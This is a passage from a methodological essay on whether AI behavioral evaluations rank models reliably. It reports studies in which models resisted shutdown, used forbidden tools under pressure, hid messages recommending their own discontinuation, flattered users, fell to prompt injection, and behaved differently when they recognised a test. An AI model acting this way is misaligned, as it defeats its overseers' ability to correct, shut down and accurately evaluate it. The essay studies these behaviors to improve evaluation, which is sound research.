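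Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) report per-model results in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that allow a similar comparison. They tested 13 assistants in Portuguese on 38 topics, ranging from abortion to whether the Earth is flat. Another model played the user for five turns. In one format, the user kept pressing the assistant for its opinion, and in the other, the user argued for one side without asking for an opinion. An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported the claim and with one who opposed it.

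The median rate of sycophancy rose from 50% under direct questioning to 79% under sustained argument. Nogueira and colleagues report this as a change in rate, but their published figures give a rank correlation of only about 0.60 between the two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less sycophantic than Grok 4.2 under direct questioning (21.1% of topics against 44.7%) but more sycophantic under sustained argument (86.8% against 63.2%).

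With 38 topics per model, each of these gaps is only a little more than two standard errors, and this pair stands out partly because it is an extreme case. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall disagreement, because if the two formats measured the same thing, the small number of topics would lower the correlation only to about 0.9.

Most of the reordering comes from two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate under direct questioning but one of the higher rates under argument, and Llama 4 Maverick went from the fifth-lowest rate to the highest. Without these two, the rank correlation is 0.92. Under direct questioning, Gemini showed no clear pattern on 45% of topics and Llama on 37%, and Llama refused to engage in 30% of those conversations. The scoring doesn't count topics without a clear pattern as sycophantic, so evasive answers made both models look more independent than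 they were.

If we instead rank the assistants by how often they held or leaned toward the same position whoever was asking, the correlation between the formats rises to 0.86. Some of the apparent interaction between model and setting therefore came from how the researchers scored evasive answers.

### Rule-breaking and shutdown

Pressure changed the ranking in PropensityBench more than the tool names did. With alarming tool names and no pressure messages, models used the forbidden tool in 19% of scenarios on average. By the end of the full series of messages, they had used it in 47%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.64, even though the second set also counts failures that happen before any pressure, which should make the rankings more alike.

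Again, a single model accounts for much of the disagreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest rate without pressure (3.7%) and the second-highest with it (77.8%). If this model is excluded, the correlation is 0.87. A ranking based on the scenario without pressure would have been roughly right about most of the models but badly wrong about this one, and no one could have identified it from that scenario alone.

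Shutdown resistance can depend on a single sentence in the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes trials by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

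OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% with a clearer version, which said that shutdown came before the current task, and 2% with an instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else.

The added instruction separated three models that had behaved almost identically, which is clear evidence of an interaction. Thorstad reports rates for particular models rather than comparing full rankings, so we can't tell how often the thirteen models changed order. But the results do show that a test can lose its ability to rank models when their rates are all near the maximum, as these three were under the original instructions. An instruction strong enough to bring every model close to zero would also hide their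 differences.

Thorstad also describes a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team told them exactly how to shut themselves down, and also when it gave them a reason for the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the original trials are weak evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and its reasons are clear. That seems right. Some models may also have misunderstood what they were supposed to do, so differences between models could reflect how well they understood the instruction rather than how much they resist shutdown.

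Järviniemi and colleagues placed 23 models in 11 scenarios, most of them office work, where a model could, for example, hide a message that recommended discontinuing it. Across more than 600,000 runs, they randomly combined 12 conditions, such as whether the model faced replacement and whether its goals conflicted with the humans'. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do anything humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act.

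More capable models tended to react more to goal conflicts, but the reaction varied a lot between models, which suggests an interaction between model and condition. However, the researchers report changes in rates, not in the models' order. Their pooled analysis assumes that a condition has the same effect on the odds for every model, so the pooled estimates can't show whether that condition reorders the models.

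Researchers can also create an interaction by accident. The first versions of the study's scenarios produced almost no misbehavior, so the team modified them until some appeared. If researchers do this with only one model, they select scenarios that happen to make that model misbehave, and it will probably look worse than others that are just as likely to misbehave in other scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing models at random while they adjusted the scenarios.

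### Paraphrased benchmarks

Rankings on ordinary benchmarks are much less sensitive to wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on the knowledge test MMLU. But Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that fewer than about 5% of pairs of models changed order. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a stable order is easier to achieve with such a wide range.

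Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models open-ended questions and checked more strictly that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by at most 5 points, although the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. They report no rank correlations, but the published accuracies show that rankings held here too. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 77 of the 78 pairs of models kept their order. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, six pairs switched order, and the two models in each of those pairs were less than a point apart.

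A model can change many of its answers when questions are paraphrased and still keep its rank, because the effects of separate paraphrases mostly cancel. Suppose rewording a question typically raises or lowers a model's chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, independently for each of 1,000 questions. The model's average then moves by only about 20 / √1,000 = 0.6 points. If a single line added to every prompt instead shifts that chance by 20 points in the same direction on every question, the average moves by the full 20.

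The behavioral studies mostly made the second kind of change, applying the same cue to every item, so its effect couldn't average out however many items they used. Many of the cues also changed the meaning of the request, while the paraphrases were supposed to preserve it. The benchmark results are therefore reassuring about incidental differences in wording, but not about changes in tone, pressure or instructions across the whole test.

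### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested than it would with a real user, and some models may detect tests more often than others.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, it expects the most capable models to realize more and more often that they are being tested, which would make its tests less useful. This is a forecast, not a measurement of how rankings change, but if recognition increases with capability, it will affect some models more than others.

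Suppose model A breaks a rule in 40% of the scenarios it takes to be real and model B in 20%, while both break it in 5% of the scenarios they recognize as tests. A recognizes 80% of the scenarios as tests, and B recognizes 10%. A's measured rate is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12%, and B's is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5%. The test ranks A as safer, although A breaks the rule twice as often in scenarios it takes to be real. More runs would make the measured rates more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong.

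Some studies vary what a scenario implies about oversight. Järviniemi and colleagues changed whether humans seemed likely to review the model's actions. Sehwag and colleagues applied one form of pressure through messages that described weaker monitoring and a smaller chance of being caught. These changes measure how a model responds to information about oversight within the scenario, but not whether it believes the scenario. A model that suspects a test may disregard any such information. It would be more informative to compare rankings from scenarios that models often identify as tests with rankings from scenarios that they rarely identify as tests.

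Apollo Research also notes that capability and propensity are hard to separate in its tests. A model may score low because it can't work out how to scheme, and a more explicit scenario could raise its score without changing its propensity to scheme.

### Sensitivity as part of the disposition

One objection to this approach is that responding to context isn't error. Huang and colleagues argue that sycophancy includes how a model reacts to social cues as well as how it answers a neutral prompt. Someone worried about distressed users wants to know how a model responds to them, and an average over calm and distressed users would hide that. Some responses to context are also desirable, such as giving an independent judgment when a user asks for one, even though they make a model's behavior less consistent.

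Sometimes researchers want to measure the response to context itself. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown. It may care little about self-preservation, or it may be reluctant to interfere with any process that humans have set up. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right just from how often the model interferes with shutdown. It would be more informative to compare how often it interferes when it can change the outcome with how often it does so when it can't.

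The objection is correct that some interactions belong in the description of a model, but this doesn't justify a ranking based on one condition. If a model's flattery depends on whether the user is upset, a test with only calm users measures only its flattery of calm users. A response to context also has to recur before it counts as a disposition, so the same models should remain the most sensitive when researchers reword the cue and use new situations.

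The published comparison of the SyPS rewordings covers only average effects. It shows that requests for reassurance generally increase agreement, but not whether the same models react most strongly each time. A model's sensitivity is also a difference between two conditions, so it can be hard to measure consistently, as with the Stroop and flanker effects.

PropensityBench measures sensitivity to tool names quite precisely. The change in score from renaming the tools had a standard deviation of about 14 points across models, while the choice of scenarios contributed about 2 points of error. But the test used only one pair of names per tool, and other names might affect different models.

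The models with the lowest scores under alarming names had the largest score increases under harmless-sounding ones, with a correlation of −0.91 between the first score and the increase. Models with higher scores had less room to rise, but this explains only part of the pattern, because it also appears in the odds. The odds rose more than sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4 and by a factor of only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the best scores under alarming names therefore seem to depend heavily on the names.

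### When to report a profile

A profile lists a model's score in each kind of situation instead of combining them. It is most useful when two models have similar averages for different reasons. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the two lowest overall scores under alarming tool names, but their scores in the benchmark's four areas differed:

| Area | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 6.7% | 3.7% |
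| Chemical security | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Self-proliferation (copying itself or gaining resources and control) | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Average | 10.5% | 12.2% |

The models' averages are too close to support a firm ranking, and so are most of their results within areas. The exception is self-proliferation, where Sonnet used the forbidden tool more than twice as often. A company that plans to let a model manage its own servers has good reason to look at that row instead of the average.

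A single score is enough if models keep nearly the same order in every situation. It can also be enough when the order changes, if the user knows how often each situation will occur. In the first example, o4-mini has a lower overall rate than o3-mini when fewer than about 67% of the forbidden tools have harmless-sounding names. A user who knows that share can weight the two scores accordingly, but other users should see both. If a single failure would do serious harm, the highest rate in any plausible situation may matter more than any average.

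A profile needs more data than an overall rate because each situation requires its own estimate. If a researcher divides 100 scenarios evenly among eight situations, the standard error of a 50% rate is about 14 points in each situation, compared with 5 points overall, and many apparent peaks and dips in the profile will be due to chance. With a limited budget, it makes sense to test two or three situations that matter for the decision thoroughly.

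## Checking whether tests of the same disposition agree

A probe can rank models consistently across new replies, wordings and settings, yet measure something narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a sycophancy probe counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Its ranking could be highly reliable and still fail to predict which models praise bad business plans. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with other tests of the same disposition and by seeing whether its scores predict how models behave in other situations.

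### Tests that share the name sycophancy

Syco-bench is a benchmark made up of four tests:

- Picking Sides measures how much a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument.
- Mirroring measures how much the model's position depends on the user's.
- Attribution Bias measures how much the model favors an idea when it is presented as the user's.
- Delusion Acceptance measures how far the model plays along with delusional statements.

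Models differ substantially on each test, but their scores on different tests are only weakly correlated. The benchmark's developers suggest that the tests may capture independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some may not fit the concept well. Noise could also explain the weak correlations. At least two tests, Mirroring and Attribution Bias, score the difference between a model's behavior in two conditions, and such difference scores often have low reliability.

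Researchers also disagree about what "sycophancy" means. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors studied by whether the model defers to the user's opinions or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly. Open agreement with a factual error appeared in 44 of the papers. Only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for feedback. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts were divided on whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts as sycophantic.

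These differences can reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models' answers to math and medical questions. Gemini gave in most often, 62.5% of the time, and ChatGPT least often, 56.7%. Across the three models, about three quarters of the cases counted as sycophancy were changes from a wrong answer to a correct one. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, so both tests could be reliable and still disagree about Gemini.

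Tests with similar content often agree. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared many alignment tests across models and found strong correlations between two sycophancy tests and between two tests of how models handle missing information. But two tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did not correlate strongly.

People also seem to perceive sycophancy as several related things. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had each participant rate a chatbot in one conversation. The ratings formed three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.62 between them. Because the ratings are of single conversations, we can't infer from these correlations whether the models that agree most also flatter most.

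### What a weak correlation can mean

Before concluding that two tests measure different dispositions, a researcher should check how strong a correlation their reliabilities allow, using the same formula that limits what a ranking can predict:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose models' true scores on two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.8, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.31. It is low mainly because of measurement error, but someone who sees only the 0.31 might conclude that the tests have little in common. That conclusion would be correct if both tests had a reliability of 0.9, because an observed correlation of 0.31 would then imply a true correlation of only 0.34.

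The correction needs a reliability estimate that matches the claim. Rerunning the same scenarios usually gives an estimate that is too high for a claim about a disposition, so the correction would be too small. The formula also assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If one judge scores both tests and is unfairly harsh on the same models each time, the observed correlation will be too high, and the correction will inflate it further.

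These estimates are very uncertain when there are few models. An observed correlation of 0.5 across 12 models has a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0.83. For the observed 0.31, the interval is −0.32 to 0.75. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 widens that interval to between −0.83 and well past 1, so the data are compatible with almost any true correlation. With 100 models, the interval around 0.5 would shrink to between 0.34 and 0.63.

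### Four agent-safety benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from the user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking ethical or legal rules. Five of the models scored as follows, with higher numbers meaning less safe behavior:

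| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement. The strongest correlation between two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was negative (Kendall's tau = −0.53, p = 0.016). No pair's correlation met the stricter significance threshold needed when testing six pairs.

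Some of this disagreement is weak evidence about the models' dispositions. Ten of the eleven models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so it could not rank those ten against each other. AgentHarm used just 50 tasks, and every model except Grok scored between 4% and 20%. Treating these scores as simple failure rates gives a reliability of only about 0.4 among those ten models, compared with about 0.7 for ODCV-Bench. With reliabilities this low, scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench would correlate at only about 0.54 even if both measured exactly the same disposition. The rank correlation in the published scores is about 0.06, but with ten models the uncertainty interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7.

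AgentDojo's tests in four settings, including banking and travel, ranked the models similarly (tau between 0.76 and 0.92), so its results can't be dismissed as noise. Random error alone also wouldn't produce a strongly negative correlation, because it pulls correlations toward zero.

There is no strong reason to expect resistance to injected instructions and avoidance of misconduct to be one trait. To resist an injection, an agent has to treat text in an email as information, not as an order. To avoid misconduct, it has to refuse a harmful request from its own user, or accept missing a target. A model that obeys every instruction it reads could follow a company's rules and still be easy to hijack. Someone whose agent will read emails from strangers should therefore look at injection tests, whatever the model's misconduct score.

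The AgentDojo results should be checked, though. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every AgentDojo attack but resisted all 50 from InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, but this doesn't fit the InjecAgent results. They calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, so the check should confirm whether a higher security score means that more attacks failed or that more succeeded. Recalculating W from the rounded scores, with the usual adjustment for ties, gives about 0.19 as published and 0.56 with the AgentDojo column reversed. The second figure would be statistically significant evidence that the benchmarks agree.

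### A general alignment factor

The best evidence that different alignment tests agree comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, privacy protection and sabotage. Many scenarios last several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 per customer. If the model points out the problem, the user cites WeWork and Uber, and later their own experience as a founder. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the models' behavior from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

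The average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 216 of the 276 pairs of models (78%) differed significantly. Most of the uncertainty was in the middle, where the models ranked 6th to 18th were within 0.55 points of one another and neighbors were often too close to rank reliably. The test can therefore distinguish strong, middling and weak models but doesn't establish a precise order for all 24.

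*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found no significant difference between any two models after correction, although their average scores across ten areas of safety ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. This is probably because the analysis treated each model's ten area averages as the sample. Those averages varied so much that the 34-point gap between the best and worst models had a standard error of about 12 points. That variation counts as error only if the claim being made about the models extends to kinds of harm beyond these ten.

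Petrova and Burden then asked whether models that did well on one behavior also did well on others. The correlations between behaviors averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variance between models. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. They call the first component a general alignment factor and compare it to the general factor in human intelligence, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

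Self-preservation was the only behavior that correlated negatively with the factor (−0.113). Petrova and Burden interpret this as well-aligned models showing less self-preservation. But they give a 5 to a model that supports human oversight, so a negative correlation would mean that models with better scores on the other behaviors scored slightly worse on this one. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so it is safest to conclude that the study found no clear relationship.

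### Other explanations for a single factor

A general factor could reflect a real disposition or the way researchers built and scored the test. Petrova and Burden generated many of their scenarios with the same two automated tools. If those scenarios have a recognizable style, models that handle the style well could score higher on everything. Some of the 37 behaviors also overlap heavily. For example, they include deception, strategic deception and deception resistance, and scores for the first two correlated at 0.93.

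Overlap between tests can make a factor look more general than it is. If 20 of 37 tests measured exactly the same disposition and the other 17 were unrelated to it and to one another, the first component would explain 20 / 37 = 54% of the variance. Such overlap can't fully explain the result here, because most correlations would then be near zero, and nearly all were positive.

Using one judge is another possible cause. To check whether the Claude judge favored its own family, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 transcripts. All three judges rated Claude models higher than the rest by similar amounts, so it probably didn't. The Claude judge's scores also correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 50 transcripts, but the judge and the human raters largely disagreed about which specific faults had occurred. The judge may therefore have scored partly on overall impression,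 which would raise the correlations between behaviors. A better check would be to assign different behaviors to different judges and see whether the factor remains.

General capability probably explains a substantial part of the factor. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes benchmark performance, the correlation between capability and the alignment factor was 0.72, which means they share 52% of their variance. If that figure applies to all 24 models, the part of the factor unrelated to capability accounts for about 0.48 × 60.2% = 29% of the variance in behavior scores. This estimate is rough because the interval for the correlation runs from 0.40 to 0.89, or from 16% to 78% shared variance.

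A model may also fail an alignment test because it doesn't notice the error in what it is given. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered competition problems to ask for proofs of false statements, and counted how often ten models "proved" them. This sycophancy rate correlated at −0.62 with the models' success on the original problems. On the 321 problems that called for full proofs, most models were much more likely to accept the false version of a problem if they couldn't solve the original. GPT-5 accepted it 47.7% of the time when it couldn't solve the original, compared with 21.5% when it could.

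Looking only at the proof problems each model could solve changes the ranking somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from fifth-least sycophantic to second, and GPT-OSS-120B from third to sixth. GPT-OSS-120B's sycophancy rate was 21 points lower than that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B overall, but only 1 point lower on solved problems. The comparison is imperfect because each model solved a different set of problems, but much of the gap between these two models seems to reflect mathematical ability. This matters more if the ranking is supposed to describe willingness to contradict the user than if someone just wants fewer false proofs, since those mislead the user whatever the cause.

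Companies' priorities could also produce a general factor. A company that invests heavily in honesty training may also invest in privacy and resistance to manipulation. The factor would still help a buyer choose between current models, but it wouldn't show that training a model to be more honest also makes it protect privacy, a possibility that Petrova and Burden raise. Testing that would require training models on one behavior and measuring the others.

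A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted the data poorly and explained 47% of the variance, while three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77), a trade-off that an average "safety score" would hide.

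These three factors may not be pure dispositions either, because they match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. Both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor were scored by matching strings of text, and both in the truthfulness factor used other automated scoring tools. The trade-off over refusals makes sense whatever the scoring method, but rescoring all eight benchmarks the same way would show how much of the remaining factor pattern depends on scoring.

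The range of behaviors tested also affects the result. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in a benchmark of only harmful requests, as one would expect if models have a general tendency to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included harmless requests and factual questions, so other differences between models could appear. Petrova and Burden covered 37 behaviors, but none was specifically about refusing harmless requests.

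Psychologists separate the effect of a disposition from the effect of the test method by measuring several dispositions in several ways. For example, researchers could measure both flattery and rule-breaking with written scenarios and with agent tasks, using different judges for the two kinds of test. If the tests capture the dispositions, the two flattery scores should correlate more strongly with each other than flattery does with rule-breaking on the same kind of test. Contreras used a table of such correlations to compare a questionnaire written for chatbots with a standard human personality questionnaire. But the model rates itself on both questionnaires, so a habit of choosing high numbers could make the scores agree.

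### Questionnaires and behavior

Asking models about themselves takes much less work than observing them in hundreds of scenarios, so it would be useful if the answers predicted behavior. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* compared 17 models' answers on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with what they did in realistic tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

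Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, although with 17 models the interval is about −0.01 to 0.78. But the questionnaires correlated weakly or negatively with behavior. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more bias in the letters or housing recommendations. One plausible reason is that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers responses learned in safety training that an ordinary request for a letter doesn't.

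Low reliability could explain a weak correlation but not a clearly negative one. The letter task may also be a poor measure of sexism, because it counted stereotypically gendered words. Describing a woman as warm and generous raised a model's sexism score, but a model can do that without holding the views in the questionnaire. As with the marshmallow test, a test that fails to predict one outcome may still predict others.

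Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried more specific questions. Instead of asking about broad traits such as agreeableness, they asked about attitudes and intentions toward the exact behavior they would then test. They ran each of eleven models under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. In some runs the questions and the task were in one conversation, and in others they were in separate ones. The average correlations were:

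| Behavior | Questions and task together | In separate conversations | Consistency of the behavior itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

(The last column compares a model's behavior in the two arrangements under the same settings.)

The broad personality questions predicted almost nothing even within one conversation. The specific questions did better, but their link with sycophancy disappeared when the model could no longer see its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had influenced the behavior. For implicit bias, the relationship was negative whether or not the model could see those answers. It tended to give more stereotyped responses under the settings where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid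 bias. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but didn't restore the link with sycophancy.

These correlations compare settings within one model, so they don't show whether the models that report the strongest intentions to agree are also the most sycophantic. Low reliability also partly explains the sycophancy result. On average, the settings that made a model more sycophantic in one arrangement didn't do so in the other, so there were no consistent differences between settings for a questionnaire to predict. There could still be consistent differences between models. To study rankings, researchers would need to ask the questions and run the tasks in separate conversations, then correlate the scores across many models.

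The gap between statements and actions may also help explain the odd self-preservation result. One of Petrova and Burden's example scenarios is a question about whether the model would want its developers to remove a kill switch. The response is a stated preference, like a questionnaire answer, while many of the other scenarios pressure the model to act. If most of the self-preservation scenarios are like this one, the score may reflect what models have learned to say about shutdown more than how they would act if they faced it.

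## Finding what limits a ranking and redesigning the test

Adding scenarios, the usual remedy for an unstable ranking, helps only if the choice of scenarios causes the instability. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides a way to measure how much each condition of a test contributes to the error. An evaluator first runs a pilot in which every model gets the same scenarios in the same wordings, then splits the variance in the scores by source. The evaluator can use those variances to predict how reliable other designs would be before running them.

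For models tested on n scenarios, each in w wordings with one reply per prompt:

reliability = M / (M + MS/n + MW/w + R/(nw))

M is the variance between models. MS and MW are the interactions of the models with the scenarios and with the wordings, and R is everything else, such as randomness in the replies. Effects that are the same for every model don't appear in the formula.

*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that what counts as error depends on the decision. The formula above is for a claim that covers many wordings. If the claim covers only one wording, MW belongs with M in the numerator.

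### More scenarios or more wordings

Suppose a judge rates each reply for flattery from 0 to 100, and a pilot gives M = 4, MS = 20, MW = 6 and R = 100. The models' true scores then have a standard deviation of only 2 points. With 50 scenarios in one wording, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 20/50 + 6/1 + 100/50) = 4 / 12.4 = 0.32. Other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Replies per model | Reliability | Pairs of models in the right order |
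|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, one wording | 50 | 0.32 | 69% |
| 500 scenarios, one wording | 500 | 0.39 | 71% |
| Endless scenarios, one wording | endless | 0.40 | 72% |
| 13 scenarios, each in four wordings | 52 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 50 scenarios, each in ten wordings | 500 | 0.77 | 84% |

(The last column assumes bell curves, as before.)

Using ten times as many scenarios barely improves the ranking. MW is the smallest of the three error variances, but it doesn't average out when there is only one wording, so reliability can't rise above 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40. Collecting the same number of replies, 500, from 50 scenarios in ten wordings each nearly doubles the reliability. Even 52 replies spread over four wordings give a more reliable ranking than 500 replies in one wording.

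For a fixed number of replies, the error is smallest when the ratio of scenarios to wordings, n/w, equals MS/MW. Here that ratio is about 3.3, so the best design has roughly 41 scenarios in 12 wordings, but its reliability is still about 0.77. An evaluator who can write 500 different scenarios could instead divide them among the ten wordings, 50 to each. Every reply then comes from a different scenario, and the reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 20/500 + 6/10 + 100/500) = 0.83.

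The usual checks would miss the problem in the 500-scenario test. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the scenarios would give an estimated reliability of about 10 / 10.24 = 0.98 for the full test. Both halves use the same wording, so each model's particular reaction to that wording gets counted as a lasting difference between models. The test's true reliability for ranking models across many wordings is 0.39.

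Published coefficients sometimes measure a different kind of consistency. In their study of ten models, Yu and Rau report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.92 for every AI judge. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions agree, here the six questions that each judge answered about a reply. A high alpha doesn't show that the models would rank in the same order on 20 other conflicts.

The pilot can be fairly small, such as 800 replies from eight models that each answer 20 scenarios in five wordings. To estimate MW, the evaluator averages each model's scores within each wording, then subtracts the effects of the model and the wording. The remaining variance is MW plus some noise, which the evaluator can subtract using the other variances. With so few models and wordings, the estimate of MW will typically be off by at least a quarter, and the estimate of M by more than half. The pilot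 is therefore more useful for finding the main source of error than for estimating reliability precisely.

### What limits agent leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues did the most thorough analysis of this kind for AI agents, comparing scaffolds rather than wordings. They analyzed 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison run by a Princeton research group. The data cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, whose tasks include finding information on the web, fixing software, reproducing scientific results and helping airline customers.

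Unlike a planned experiment, the leaderboards don't test every model with every scaffold. Only nine of the models appear on all nine benchmarks, and each benchmark uses two or three scaffolds. The researchers therefore fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about each variance and updates them with the data. It treats each attempt as a success or failure and estimates how much the log-odds of success vary with the AI model, the task, the scaffold and their interactions.

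They then calculated reliability for two claims, one about complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) and one about the models alone:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models alone | Models alone, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
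| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. Readers can therefore trust this leaderboard's order within a benchmark when choosing a finished system, but often not when judging which model is better regardless of the software around it.

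The last column shows the limit on how much adding tasks can help. With unlimited tasks of the same kind, the reliability for models would rise most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097, and by only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web. The two benchmarks with the most tasks are among the least reliable for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard is the most reliable with 45 tasks.

These estimates are uncertain because they rest on so few scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two different scaffolds would agree. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, 13 models formed only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so the data contain almost no information about how another scaffold would rank them. USACO's low figure may reflect this lack of data more than any real change in the ranking. Most benchmarks also pair a general-purpose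 scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and two similar scaffolds would probably agree better.

Pooling different benchmarks helped much more than adding tasks. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of the model ranking rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine, because a model's strength or weakness on any one benchmark then counts for only a ninth of its average. Based on the published variances, testing every model with a second scaffold would raise the 0.75 to roughly 0.84, though this projection depends on a very uncertain estimate of how models interact with scaffolds.

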